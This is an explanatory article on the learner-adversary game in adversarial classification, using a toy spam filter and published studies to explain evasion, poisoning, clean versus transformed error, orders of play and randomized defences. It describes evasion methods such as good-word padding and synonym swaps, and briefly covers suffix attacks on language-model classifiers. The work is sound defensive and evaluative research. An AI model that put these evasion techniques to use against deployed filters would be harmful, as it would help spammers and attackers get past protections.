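# The learner-adversary game in adversarial classification: measuring a classifier's error on data an adversary has transformed

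## How the game is played: train, transform, measure

Adversarial classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers somebody wants to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or software into malware and harmless programs. People who send spam or write malware have good reason to find out what a classifier lets through and change what they send. An ordinary test doesn't measure the effect of these changes, because the spam in the test set comes from senders who weren't reacting to that classifier.

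In the learner-adversary game, the learner trains a classifier and then holds it fixed. The adversary then alters malicious inputs, within agreed limits, so that the classifier labels them benign. The evaluator counts the classifier's mistakes on the altered inputs. Li and Vorobeychik set out the game in three steps in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), and much of what researchers now report as a classifier's robustness comes from some version of those steps. Whether such a number supports a claim of robustness depends on how the evaluator specified each step.

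### What an ordinary test measures

Training starts from the training data, a collection of examples whose correct labels are already known. A learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs on those examples match the labels as closely as possible. The learner then tries the classifier on a second set of labelled examples, the test data. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, stress that the two sets must not overlap, because the test is meant to show how well the classifier does on inputs that weren't used in training. After that, the parameters stay fixed while the classifier is in use.

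Take a spam filter that looks for four words:

score = 3·free + 2·winner − 2·meeting − 1·report − 1

Each word counts as 1 if the email contains it and 0 if it doesn't, and the filter flags the email as spam if the score is above 0. Nothing else in the email affects the score. Real filters have had the same form as this toy one. Lowd and Meek studied two popular kinds, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Both use a list of weights and a threshold, with just under 290,000 features instead of four words. In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. Words more common in legitimate mail get negative weights, as "meeting" and "report" do in the toy filter.

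Suppose the test set holds ten emails, four of them spam.

| Listed words in the email | True class | Score | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner | spam | 4 | spam |
| free | spam | 2 | spam |
| winner | spam | 1 | spam |
| free, meeting | spam | 0 | legitimate (wrong) |
| meeting | legitimate | −3 | legitimate |
| report | legitimate | −2 | legitimate |
| meeting, report | legitimate | −4 | legitimate |
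| winner, meeting | legitimate | −1 | legitimate |
| free | legitimate | 2 | spam (wrong) |
| none | legitimate | −1 | legitimate |

The filter makes two mistakes. It lets through one of the four spam emails, the one that mentions a meeting, so its false negative rate is 1/4. It also flags one of the six legitimate emails, one that contains the word "free", so its false positive rate is 1/6. Its clean error, the share of unaltered test instances it gets wrong, is 2/10.

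A learner can usually make fewer mistakes of one kind by moving the threshold, but it will make more of the other kind. If the toy filter flagged only scores above 2, the legitimate "free" email would get through, but so would the two spams that score 2 and 1. To compare filters despite this tradeoff, Lowd and Meek set each one to a 10% false positive rate and measured how much spam it missed. Some errors remain at any threshold. One spam and one legitimate email in the table both contain "free" and no other listed word, so any filter built on these four words must misclassify one of them.

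The learner treats an error of 2/10 on a test set as an estimate of the error on next week's mail because it assumes that the training emails, the test emails and next week's emails are all drawn from one probability distribution. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks on machine learning to a violation of this assumption. When there is an adversary, the distribution of malicious emails depends on the filter, because spammers write different spam for a different filter. So the learner has measured the error on one distribution but will face another, which results partly from its own choice of filter.

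Papernot and colleagues also point out that the clean error is an average, so inputs that rarely occur barely affect it. None of the ten emails contains both "winner" and "report", so the filter's label for that combination has no effect on the clean error. The combination scores 0, and a spammer who tries it gets through. A classifier can have a very low clean error and still be wrong throughout the regions that ordinary data rarely reaches, which are the regions an adversary looks for.

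### Evasion and poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether the adversary interferes before or after the learner has finished the classifier. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the inputs to a trained classifier but not the classifier itself. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for example by planting training examples, and so influences which classifier the learner produces.

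The two can do opposite kinds of damage. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a widely used filter, with emails that contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The victim correctly marks these emails as spam and retrains the filter on them. The filter then counts words from everyday correspondence as evidence of spam and starts to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, it misclassified so much legitimate mail that Nelson and colleagues judged most users would gain nothing by keeping it. The attack is much more conspicuous when measured in words, because attack emails that made up 2% of the messages held six to seven times as much text as the original data. This kind of poisoning works through false positives, and its effect on the classification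 of spam itself was marginal.

In the toy filter, a poisoner would try to raise the weight of "meeting" so that ordinary office mail looks suspicious. An evader leaves the weight at −2 and adds the word to the spam. The learner-adversary game covers only evasion, so a classifier can do very well in it even if somebody has tampered with its training data. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), a longer article in which Li and Vorobeychik extended their work, explicitly excludes poisoning.

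### The three steps

Li and Vorobeychik call the classifier g. They label malicious instances +1 and benign ones −1, so g(x) = +1 means the classifier flags the instance x as malicious.

1. The learner uses the training data to choose a classifier g.
2. For every malicious instance, an adversary searches for the cheapest altered version that g labels benign, subject to a cost budget and a query budget.
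3. The evaluator measures the error of g on a new data set in which the adversary's version has replaced each malicious instance.

The learner first trains a classifier. It can do this in the usual way, by picking the parameters that minimise the total loss on the training data plus a penalty for needless complexity. The loss grows as the classifier's answers get worse. The learner may instead train with the adversary in mind. The evaluator follows the same procedure either way, so it can compare a defended classifier with an undefended one.

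The second step contains most of the modelling. A data set of old spam does not record what the spammers wanted, so Li and Vorobeychik infer it from the spam itself. They treat each malicious instance as an "ideal instance", the input its sender would choose if there were no classifier, and assign each one its own adversary. A test set with 1,000 spams thus contains 1,000 adversaries, who act independently and differ in what they are trying to say.

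This assumption is convenient but not entirely safe. Spammers had been fighting filters for years before anybody collected the data, so some of the messages that look ideal had already been changed to get past filters. Lowd and Meek found, for example, that adding random dictionary words to a spam email would make it look more like spam, which they attributed to the many spammers who were already padding their messages with random words.

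If an adversary could send anything, it could get past a spam filter with a polite note about a meeting, but the note would sell nothing. To rule this out, Li and Vorobeychik attach a cost c(x′, x) to sending x′ in place of the ideal instance x, and the adversary looks for the lowest-cost x′ that passes the filter, meaning g(x′) = −1. In the simplest version, the cost is the sum of the changed features, each weighted by how much the adversary cares about it. This sum overstates the cost when a spammer can use a synonym, such as "cash" for "money". The evaluator also has to specify which altered versions are legal, and these make up the transformation set.

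Two budgets limit the adversary's search. The cost budget is the largest total change the adversary will accept, and the query budget is the number of times it may test an input on the classifier. Li and Vorobeychik justify the query budget by pointing out that querying a spam filter means sending a real batch of emails, which costs something. In one of their comparisons both budgets were 5; in another the cost budget was 20 and the query budget was 10. If the least-changed version the adversary has found still exceeds the cost budget, it sends the ideal instance unchanged, even though the filter will catch it. The evaluator therefore never counts an email as a successful evasion if it required more change than the adversary would accept.

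This adversary, the spammer, wants to get a message delivered at the lowest cost and stops once the message passes the filter; hurting the learner isn't the goal. Other models assume an adversary who maximizes the learner's loss. In their 2018 article, Li and Vorobeychik object that this assumption is overly conservative and departs from how the literature usually models evasion.

The third step requires a new data set. The adversary has to run the search again on malicious instances that the learner did not use for training, or the evaluator will measure how well the classifier remembers its training data. This requirement is easy to violate. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a recent evaluation of text-message filters, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) hardened their classifiers by retraining them on altered copies of spam sampled from the test set, so part of the test material was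 not entirely new to those classifiers.

### The error as a formula

Let n be the number of test instances. Let FP be the number of benign ones with g(x) = +1, and FN the number of malicious ones with g(x) = −1. Then

clean error = (FP + FN) / n

For each malicious instance x, let z be the cheapest version with g(z) = −1 that the adversary finds within the query budget, and let B be the cost budget. The adversary sends

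x′ = z, if there is such a z and c(z, x) ≤ B

x′ = x, otherwise

Write FN′ for the number of malicious instances with g(x′) = −1. Then

transformed error = (FP + FN′) / n

Li and Vorobeychik (2018) split what they call adversarial risk in the same way, into a sum over the unchanged benign instances and a sum over the malicious instances after the adversary has changed them. They use a loss instead of a count of mistakes because they want to train classifiers with this risk as well as evaluate them.

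FP is the same in both formulas because benign instances are left unchanged, on the assumption that people who send ordinary mail aren't trying to evade the classifier. FN′ can't be smaller than FN, because if a malicious instance already gets through, its sender's lowest-cost option is to leave it unchanged, at a cost of zero. The gap between the transformed error and the clean error therefore comes only from malicious instances that the classifier used to catch and now misses.

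Published evaluations do not always keep to this, and the difference can be large. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained two phishing filters, one using logistic regression on word frequencies and one built on DistilBERT, a small language model. The filters' accuracies were 98.59% and 99.04% on clean data but fell to 64.00% and 63.64% on an adversarial test set of 163 phishing emails and 112 legitimate ones. About four fifths of the mistakes were false alarms rather than missed phishing emails, a pattern that Ahmed and Pourmoafi also point out. The first filter missed 21 phishing emails and flagged 78 legitimate ones; the second missed 15 and flagged 85.

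Under the rules of the game, the false positive rates could not have changed. If the two filters had kept their clean-data rates (1.57% and 0.68%) on the 112 legitimate emails, the total error would have been about 8% for the first filter and 6% for the second, but the published accuracies imply 36% for both. Ahmed and Pourmoafi also departed from the game by taking the adversarial set ready-made from other researchers' earlier work, so nobody searched for emails that would get past these two filters in particular. Such a set can make a filter look worse than the game would, because its legitimate mail is unfamiliar too, or better, because its phishing emails are not aimed at that filter. The filters' accuracy did drop by 35 percentage points on this set, but that drop does not measure the transformed error as the game defines it.

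The classifier and the benign mail stay fixed during the game. Once the learner has chosen g, it does not retrain, change its threshold or block senders who test suspiciously many variants. Operators of real filters do retrain, and researchers disagree about how much this helps. Lowd and Meek had encouraging preliminary results with frequent retraining. Li and Vorobeychik call it a weak solution, since spammers adapt quickly and every round of retraining needs people to label new email. Either way, the transformed error describes the period between training runs, when only the adversary can react.

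### The ten emails after the adversary has moved

The adversary attacking the toy filter may only add words, at a cost of 1 each. Ruling out deletion is reasonable for a spammer who needs to keep the sales pitch. Adding "free" or "winner" would only raise the score, so the useful words are "meeting", which lowers it by 2, and "report", which lowers it by 1. We also assume the query budget is large enough for the adversary to try every combination.

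| Spam | Score | Cheapest version that passes | New score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner | 4 | none exists | n/a | n/a |
| free | 2 | free, meeting | 0 | 1 |
| winner | 1 | winner, report | 0 | 1 |
| free, meeting | 0 | unchanged | 0 | 0 |

With a cost budget of 1, the second spam gets through by adding "meeting". Adding "report" would leave its score at 1, still above the threshold. The third gets through with either word, and the fourth already got through unaltered. The filter still catches the first, because the best single addition only lowers its score from 4 to 2. Three of the four spams now pass, and the filter still wrongly flags the unaltered legitimate email that contains "free", so the transformed error is (1 + 3)/10 = 4/10, twice the clean error.

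Doubling the budget to 2 leaves the transformed error at 4/10. The adversary can now add both words to the first spam, but that only lowers its score to 1, and the filter flags anything above 0. No listed word with a negative weight remains, so no budget would get this spam through when the rules allow only additions. The adversary therefore sends it unchanged. Because the search covered every possibility, 4/10 is also the worst-case error, which is the highest transformed error that any adversary could cause under these rules.

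If the third spammer had picked "meeting" instead of "report", the spam would have contained "winner" and "meeting", the same listed words as one of the legitimate emails in the test set. The filter could then catch the spam only by flagging that legitimate email as well. Evasion often forces this tradeoff on the learner, since a lower threshold would catch the missed spam but also produce more false positives.

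Lowd and Meek did the same calculation for filters of realistic size. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. To make the two filters comparable, they rescaled the weights so that the median caught spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the caught spam through. An adversary with no access to the filter, who picked words by comparing public text collections with an archive of spam, needed 112 words against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter, using the best collection for each. An adversary who could send test messages to the filter needed about 30 words against either.

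On clean data, the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer false negatives than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But given its weights, adding the single most useful good word moved the median spam 63% of the way to getting past it, compared with 13% for the best word against naive Bayes. An adversary has to find that word first, though, and one guessing from public collections needed more words against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes in three collections out of four. Which filter is weaker therefore depends on what the adversary can find out, which the error on clean data does not measure.

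Li and Vorobeychik found that the classifier with the lowest clean error can also differ from the one with the lowest error against an adversary. They trained four kinds of classifier on email from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company mail, and varied the number of words the classifier could use from 5 to 1,000. Clean error was typically lowest at a moderate number of words, but the best number was higher when the adversary could transform its emails. A learner who prunes the word list to minimise clean error removes words that seem redundant, and the adversary will switch to those words. For example, leaving "complimentary" out of a filter that already checks for "free" does little harm on old spam, but the filter misses a good deal more once spammers substitute one word for the other. When malicious mail made up a significant part of the traffic, evasion could account for most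 of the total error, so choosing a classifier by clean error meant minimising the smaller part of that total.

### From spam filters to language models

The game's design comes from spam filtering. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could fool a linear filter and leave the message readable. The paper was written partly to correct the many later authors who start the history in 2014, with the discovery that imperceptible changes to a picture fool deep neural networks. In practice, spammers misspelled incriminating words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 they began to put the whole message into an attached image. When filters started to extract text from images, the spammers added visual noise. Biggio and Roli conclude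 that a designer should simulate the next attack before deployment, and the game is a way to do that.

Researchers now run versions of the game on most kinds of classifier. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion attacks on image, text, audio and video classifiers and on detectors of malware and network intrusion. Image benchmarks usually have no malicious class, so the evaluator alters test images of every class, and the error formula no longer needs a term for unaltered examples.

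The design has hardly changed in spam filtering, where it began. Salman and colleagues held back 5,000 legitimate text messages and 5,000 spam messages for testing, and altered 300 of the spam messages under fixed rules. For changes a reader could notice, they altered only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, changed at most one character per keyword, and kept links and phone numbers intact so that the scam would still work. They report false positive and false negative rates separately. Before any alteration, the most accurate of the public models they tested missed 9.44% of the spam and flagged 0.64% of the legitimate messages.

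Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) applied the design to language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, turning the models into classifiers for six tasks, including email spam detection. Their adversary may add a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. The smallest and largest models they list, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, all reached at least 98% accuracy on clean spam data, but larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On the spam task, one attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one from the same family with 124 million.

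Howe and colleagues report an attack success rate instead of a transformed error. They take only the examples that the model classified correctly before the attack and measure the fraction it gets wrong afterwards, since a mistake on any other example might show a lack of ability rather than of robustness. In the ten-email test set, the filter caught three spam emails before the attack and missed two of those three afterwards. The same attack therefore gives an attack success rate of 2/3 on the spam and a transformed error of 4/10.

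## Who moves last and what each side knows

The ten-email example favored the adversary, who saw the finished filter before choosing which words to add, while the learner could not respond. The same filter would have a different error if the players moved in a different order.

Suppose the adversary can add one word to the spam that contains only "free". The toy filter, filter A, subtracts 2 for "meeting" and 1 for "report", so adding "meeting" gets this spam through but adding "report" doesn't. Suppose the learner could also use filter B, which subtracts 1 for "meeting" and 2 for "report".

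| Word added | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | missed | caught |
| report | caught | missed |

If the adversary knows which filter is running, it picks a word that filter misses, and the spam always gets through. If the learner sees the word before picking a filter, it always catches the spam. If neither sees the other's choice and both toss a coin, the spam gets through half the time. Filter A's error on this one spam can therefore be 1, 0 or 1/2, with no change to the filter.

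### Simultaneous play and leader-follower play

In game theory, two moves are simultaneous if neither player knows the other's move when choosing, even if one chooses earlier. The usual solution for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game in the table above has no equilibrium in which both players pick a fixed option, because in every cell one of them would rather switch. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a coin.

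In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Li and Vorobeychik's three steps have this form, with the learner as leader.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that this is the right order for spam filtering because a Nash strategy is safe for the learner only under three conditions. First, the adversary must be rational and play its part of the equilibrium; otherwise, both players may fare arbitrarily badly. Second, there must be only one equilibrium, because a filter from one equilibrium combined with an attack from another can also turn out arbitrarily badly. Third, the adversary must know nothing about the filter before writing its spam.

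A spammer who can send test messages violates the last condition, and the other two then no longer protect the learner. The spammer can probe the filter by trial and error and keep whatever gets through, which need not be the equilibrium attack. A unique equilibrium lets each player predict what the other will do, but a spammer who can test the filter doesn't need that prediction. The leader-follower game still assumes that the adversary acts in its own interest, but it doesn't require the adversary to be ignorant of the filter or to find an equilibrium.

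Seeing the filter doesn't help the adversary if the game has an equilibrium in which each player picks one option rather than randomizing, because the adversary's move is then already its best response to the learner's. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The defender chooses whether to use a defended model, and the attacker chooses whether to build its attack on a defended one. In equilibrium both choose the defended model, and accuracy under attack is 70.53% whether or not the attacker sees the defender's choice first. Where the two orders of play gave different results, seeing the choice helped the attacker. It can never hurt the attacker in that game, because the defender has to commit to a single model.

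Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, gave conditions under which simultaneous play has exactly one equilibrium, after Kanzow had found a flaw in the proof of an earlier theorem. Their game penalizes the learner for a complex filter and the sender for changing its emails. If all emails count equally, there is a single equilibrium whenever the product of the two penalty strengths is at least 1. In their experiments, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the product was 0.25. With weaker penalties, some runs reached different equilibria or never settled.

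They then scored an ordinary filter and an equilibrium filter against two kinds of sender, using mail from an email service provider. The scores below are F-measures, which combine the share of spam a filter catches with the share of the messages it flags that are spam (1 is perfect).

| Filter | Senders who change nothing | Senders who play the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
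| Nash logistic regression | 0.924 | 0.925 |

The ordinary filter does better than the equilibrium filter in the first column and worse in the second, so the choice of column determines which filter looks better. Even the second column may overstate how well the ordinary filter performs, because the equilibrium attack is the best response to the equilibrium filter, and nobody recomputed it as a response to ordinary logistic regression.

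Tests on real mail do not settle which order of play is the better model. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old messages from four collections and tested them on later ones. Their best leader-follower filter did significantly better than the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14. Both clearly beat filters trained without an adversary in mind. But the senders of that mail had never seen any of these filters, so the test could hardly show what happens when a spammer probes a filter. The case for leader-follower play rests much more on spammers' ability to probe than on these scores.

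### Dalvi and colleagues' experiment

In the experiment that founded the field, the learner moved last. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a game in which both players weigh gains against losses. The learner gains from correct labels and loses from mistakes, and measuring a feature may also count as a loss. The adversary gains when a malicious instance gets through, and every change it makes counts as a loss.

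Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute a Nash equilibrium because there are too many possible classifiers. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a classifier may label each one either way, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible classifiers. The toy filter's four words already allow 65,536. The researchers also considered it highly unrealistic to assume that the opponent plays optimally. Instead, they let each player move once. The learner trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the adversary finds its best attack on that filter, and the learner replies with a new filter.

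The main data set, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The adversary gains 20 for each spam that gets through and loses 1 for each word it adds, so it will add up to 20 words. In a second scenario, it can only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, again losing 1 for each. The learner gains 1 for every correct label and loses 1 for every missed spam. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for every legitimate message it flags.

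The adversary solves a version of the knapsack problem to find the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past the naive Bayes filter. If the set costs too much, it sends the message unchanged. The learner's new filter reasons backwards from this. For each incoming message x′, it works out which original spams the adversary would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x that the adversary would send as x′

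It then uses this sum instead of the ordinary naive Bayes estimate. A message full of innocent words may be quite probable as disguised spam even if it is improbable as original spam.

These results use a penalty of 10 for flagging a legitimate message. The last column applies the error formula from the previous section to the published counts.

| Adversary's changes | Filter | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail flagged (of 2,412) | Error |
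|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | naive Bayes | 94 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Up to 20 added words | naive Bayes | 481 | 2 | 16.7% |
| Up to 20 added words | adversary-aware | 93 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Synonym swaps | naive Bayes | 408 | 2 | 14.2% |
| Synonym swaps | adversary-aware | 164 | 1 | 5.7% |

When the adversary could add words, it got every spam past the naive Bayes filter. The new filter missed 93, one fewer than naive Bayes had missed with no adversary. The new filter also stopped flagging legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the adversary rarely sends spam unaltered, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is now more likely to be legitimate. When the penalty for false positives rose to 1,000, the new filter missed 164 spams after words were added, again one fewer than naive Bayes missed on clean data.

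The adversary in this experiment assumes that the learner doesn't know it exists, and it aims every message at the old naive Bayes filter. The learner then replies with the adversary-aware filter, and the game stops. The 481 is therefore a transformed error count for naive Bayes. The 93 is the number of spams that got past the new filter, but Dalvi and colleagues computed the attack against naive Bayes, so the 93 doesn't measure how many would get past if the adversary targeted the new filter.

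An adversary who knew about the new filter could do better by exploiting its rule. In the toy example, adding one innocent word to the spam that contains only "winner" gets it past the old filter, so the new filter checks for "winner" plus one innocent word. Suppose the spammer adds both "meeting" and "report" instead. One word would have been enough, so this message is not the smallest successful disguise for any original spam. The new filter therefore finds no disguised spam to add to its sum, uses the old filter's classification, and lets the message through. This attack needs only one extra word. The published figures don't show how many of the 481 spams could have escaped this way with at most 20 added words, because Dalvi and colleagues never ran the attack.

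### When the game goes on

In a longer game on Ling-Spam, the adversary attacked by adding words. In each round it trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's outputs and aimed its next attack at that model. The learner then built a new adversary-aware filter. This filter did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's utility alternated between two values.

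This happens because the adversary can only add words. It fills its spam with whichever words currently look most innocent. The next model is trained on that spam and no longer treats those words as innocent, so the adversary switches to others. Once the first set has disappeared from spam, it looks innocent again, and the adversary goes back to it. An evaluator who measured a single round would report one of the two values, depending on the round. The learner also moved last in every round, so both values are favourable to it.

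Outside an experiment, nobody assigns which side moves last. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) studies people who adjust their own data to get a better decision from an algorithm, and attributes the order of play to how often each side updates. The side that updates less often becomes the leader, and the other side can respond to it. On this view, the transformed error suits a filter that is retrained every few months while spammers change their templates daily, but is much less suited to one that relearns within minutes. The paper also found cases in which both sides were better off when the people led and the algorithm followed, though it tested only linear and logistic regression with simple preferences.

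### What the adversary can find out

Dalvi and colleagues assume their single-round adversary fully knows the features, the learned probabilities and the learner's costs. Brückner and colleagues call the assumption of full information about the filter a pessimistic approximation, since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish complete descriptions of their defences. A real adversary may only be able to send inputs and see how the classifier labels them.

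In theory, keeping a classifier secret gives it little protection. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a learner can efficiently train a classifier of some type, an adversary can efficiently copy it. The adversary collects inputs with the labels the classifier gives them and trains on this data. Because the learner's own classifier fits the data perfectly, the algorithm that trained it will also find the adversary a close match, given enough examples. In the paper's experiments with company email, copying worked better against a support vector machine than against naive Bayes, largely because the support vector machine is the better learning algorithm, which helps the adversary as well as the learner.

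However, the theorem assumes plenty of examples, and a spammer may be able to make only a handful of queries. It also guarantees only that the copy and the original agree on most inputs of the kind the adversary collected. Altered spam may not be of that kind, so the two can disagree on it. Secrecy also hindered Lowd and Meek's adversary, which needed almost four times as many added words when it couldn't test the naive Bayes filter.

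For a fixed classifier, giving the adversary more knowledge can't lower the transformed error, because an adversary who knows everything can use any attack that a less informed one would find. The worst-case error is therefore an upper bound on the error that any less informed adversary can cause under the same rules. A low error against an adversary limited to ten queries doesn't show that the worst-case error is low, because the adversary might have found a better attack with more queries.

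### What the learner can know about the adversary

The learner also has incomplete knowledge of the adversary. Dalvi's adversary-aware filter depends on assuming that a spammer gains 20 from a delivered spam and loses 1 for each added word, but spammers don't publish these values. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate from data how strongly senders resist changing their emails. They tuned the parameter for this resistance on the newest part of their training mail, where it made almost no difference, although it mattered on later mail.

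In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) object to the game-theoretic approach mainly because standard games assume common knowledge, meaning that both players know each other's payoffs and beliefs, which they consider unrealistic in security. Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, models the problem from the learner's side only. The learner writes down probability distributions for what it doesn't know, such as the adversary's gain from a delivered spam and the adversary's estimate of its chance of being caught. It draws values from these distributions many times (1,000 in their experiments) and works out the adversary's best attack for each draw. If the best attack turns original x into message x′ in 300 of the 1,000 draws, the learner gives that attack a probability of 0.3. The filter then sums over the possible originals, as Dalvi's does, but weights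 each one by its attack probability, whereas Dalvi's filter either counts an original or ignores it.

They tested a fast version of the method on three email collections with an adversary who could add at most two words. On Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed every spam message and had an accuracy of 80.0%, while the new filter missed 5.7% of the spam and had an accuracy of 95.8%. On the Enron collection, accuracy was 53.4% for naive Bayes and 82.4% for the new filter.

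In a further experiment on common knowledge, Naveiro and colleagues varied how far the adversary's actual beliefs differed from what the learner assumed. They compared their filter, which allowed for uncertainty about those beliefs, with one that treated the assumed beliefs as certain. The two did about equally well when the adversary was much as expected, though overstating the uncertainty then reduced accuracy. Their filter was more accurate when the adversary was not as expected.

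This is good evidence that a learner shouldn't be too sure what spammers want, but weaker evidence of robustness, for the same reason as in Dalvi's experiment. In the comparison with naive Bayes, both filters faced the same altered emails, so the adversary didn't respond to each one separately. A filter that allows for many possible adversaries can still have gaps that an adversary with access to the finished filter would find.

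### Does it matter what the adversary wants?

Models whose adversary maximises the learner's loss treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Brückner and Scheffer object that real goals conflict without being exact opposites. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false positives. A learner who prepares for the worst case may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody has a reason to make. On later real mail, Brückner and Scheffer's filter trained against a worst-case sender did significantly better than their best leader-follower filter in 9 comparisons and significantly worse in 48. It still beat ordinary logistic regression in all 29 comparisons where the difference was significant.

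The dispute about motives does not matter for measuring plain error, though, provided that the adversary has full knowledge and leaves benign mail alone. Compare two adversaries with the same transformation set and cost budget B. One wants delivery at the lowest cost, like the spammer in the three-step game, and the other wants to maximise the learner's error. For a malicious instance x, let m(x) be the lowest cost of any permitted version that the classifier labels benign.

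- The cost-minimising adversary sends that version if m(x) ≤ B, and x itself otherwise. The classifier misses the instance exactly when m(x) ≤ B.
- The worst-case adversary looks for any version within the budget that the classifier labels benign. There is one exactly when m(x) ≤ B.

Both adversaries get the same instances through, so FN′ is the same, and FP doesn't change. They may send different messages, but every miss counts as 1 in the plain error (0/1 error), whether the message barely passed or passed easily. This is why the transformed error for the ten emails was also the worst-case error.

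The argument fails once the measure depends on how wrong the classifier is. Learning algorithms usually minimise such a measure, called a surrogate loss, because the plain error jumps from 0 to 1 and gives the algorithm no direction in which to improve. A common surrogate is the hinge loss, which for a spam message with score s is max(0, 1 − s). It is zero for spam the filter catches with a score of at least 1, and grows steadily as the score falls below 1. The table shows both adversaries attacking filter A with a budget of 2 added words.

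| Spam | Final score, cost-minimising | Hinge loss | Final score, worst-case | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, winner | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| free | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| winner | 0 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| free, meeting | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | | 7 |

Both adversaries get three spams through, but the hinge loss is 3 against the cost-minimising spammer and 7 against the worst-case adversary. The cost-minimising spammer stops changing a message as soon as it passes. The worst-case adversary uses its whole budget to push the score further down, which a real spammer would have no reason to do.

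The choice between a cost-minimising adversary and a worst-case one matters a good deal for training but has very little effect on the final count of mistakes. An evaluator who reports plain error under full knowledge only has to specify the spammer's budget and permitted changes, while one who reports an average loss must also specify the spammer's motives. The equality in error also depends on both adversaries finding the best attack. With a small query budget, the cost-minimising adversary may miss a version that would have passed, and the measured error then falls below the worst case.

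### Classifiers that toss a coin

The game with filters A and B suggests defending by choosing between the two at random for every email. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. Their zero-sum game has no Nash equilibrium if both sides are deterministic, and for any deterministic classifier there is a randomised one that does better.

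Randomness is also needed when the players' goals differ. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio study a simultaneous game in which attacks bring different rewards. Neither player can be predictable, because the attacker would evade a fixed rule and the defender would look for a fixed attack. In equilibrium, the defender randomizes the level of reward above which it flags an input. The attacker uses only the more rewarding attacks, mostly in proportion to how often ordinary users do the same thing. The model assumes that the attacker keeps its reward even when caught. They note that this suits fake news and malicious apps, which do harm before they are removed, but not spam that is filtered before anyone reads it.

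On the ten emails with a budget of 1, filters A and B each have a transformed error of 4/10 when used alone. If the learner tosses a coin to pick a filter for each email and the adversary can't see which was picked, the spam with only "free" gets through half the time, and the expected error falls to 3.5/10. The other spams are unaffected, because each has either a version that passes both filters or no version that passes either. With a budget of 2, the gain disappears, because the adversary adds both "meeting" and "report" to the "free" spam, which brings its score to −1 under either filter.

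Vorobeychik and Li found the same weakness in general: if an adversary can find one input that fools every classifier in the mix, the probabilities make no difference. They also worked out what happens if it can only aim at one of two classifiers. Let p be the probability that the learner uses the first, and let Δ be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. They assume that an attack on one classifier also fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. Then

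success when aiming at the first = p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

success when aiming at the second = (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ)

The adversary targets the classifier the learner is more likely to use, so the learner does best by choosing each with probability 1/2. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the probability that the two classifiers disagree on an input. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Randomizing helps much only if the classifiers disagree often, which requires at least one of them to be inaccurate. Vorobeychik and Li found that against attacks that aren't aimed at particular inputs, the learner should usually just use the more accurate classifier.

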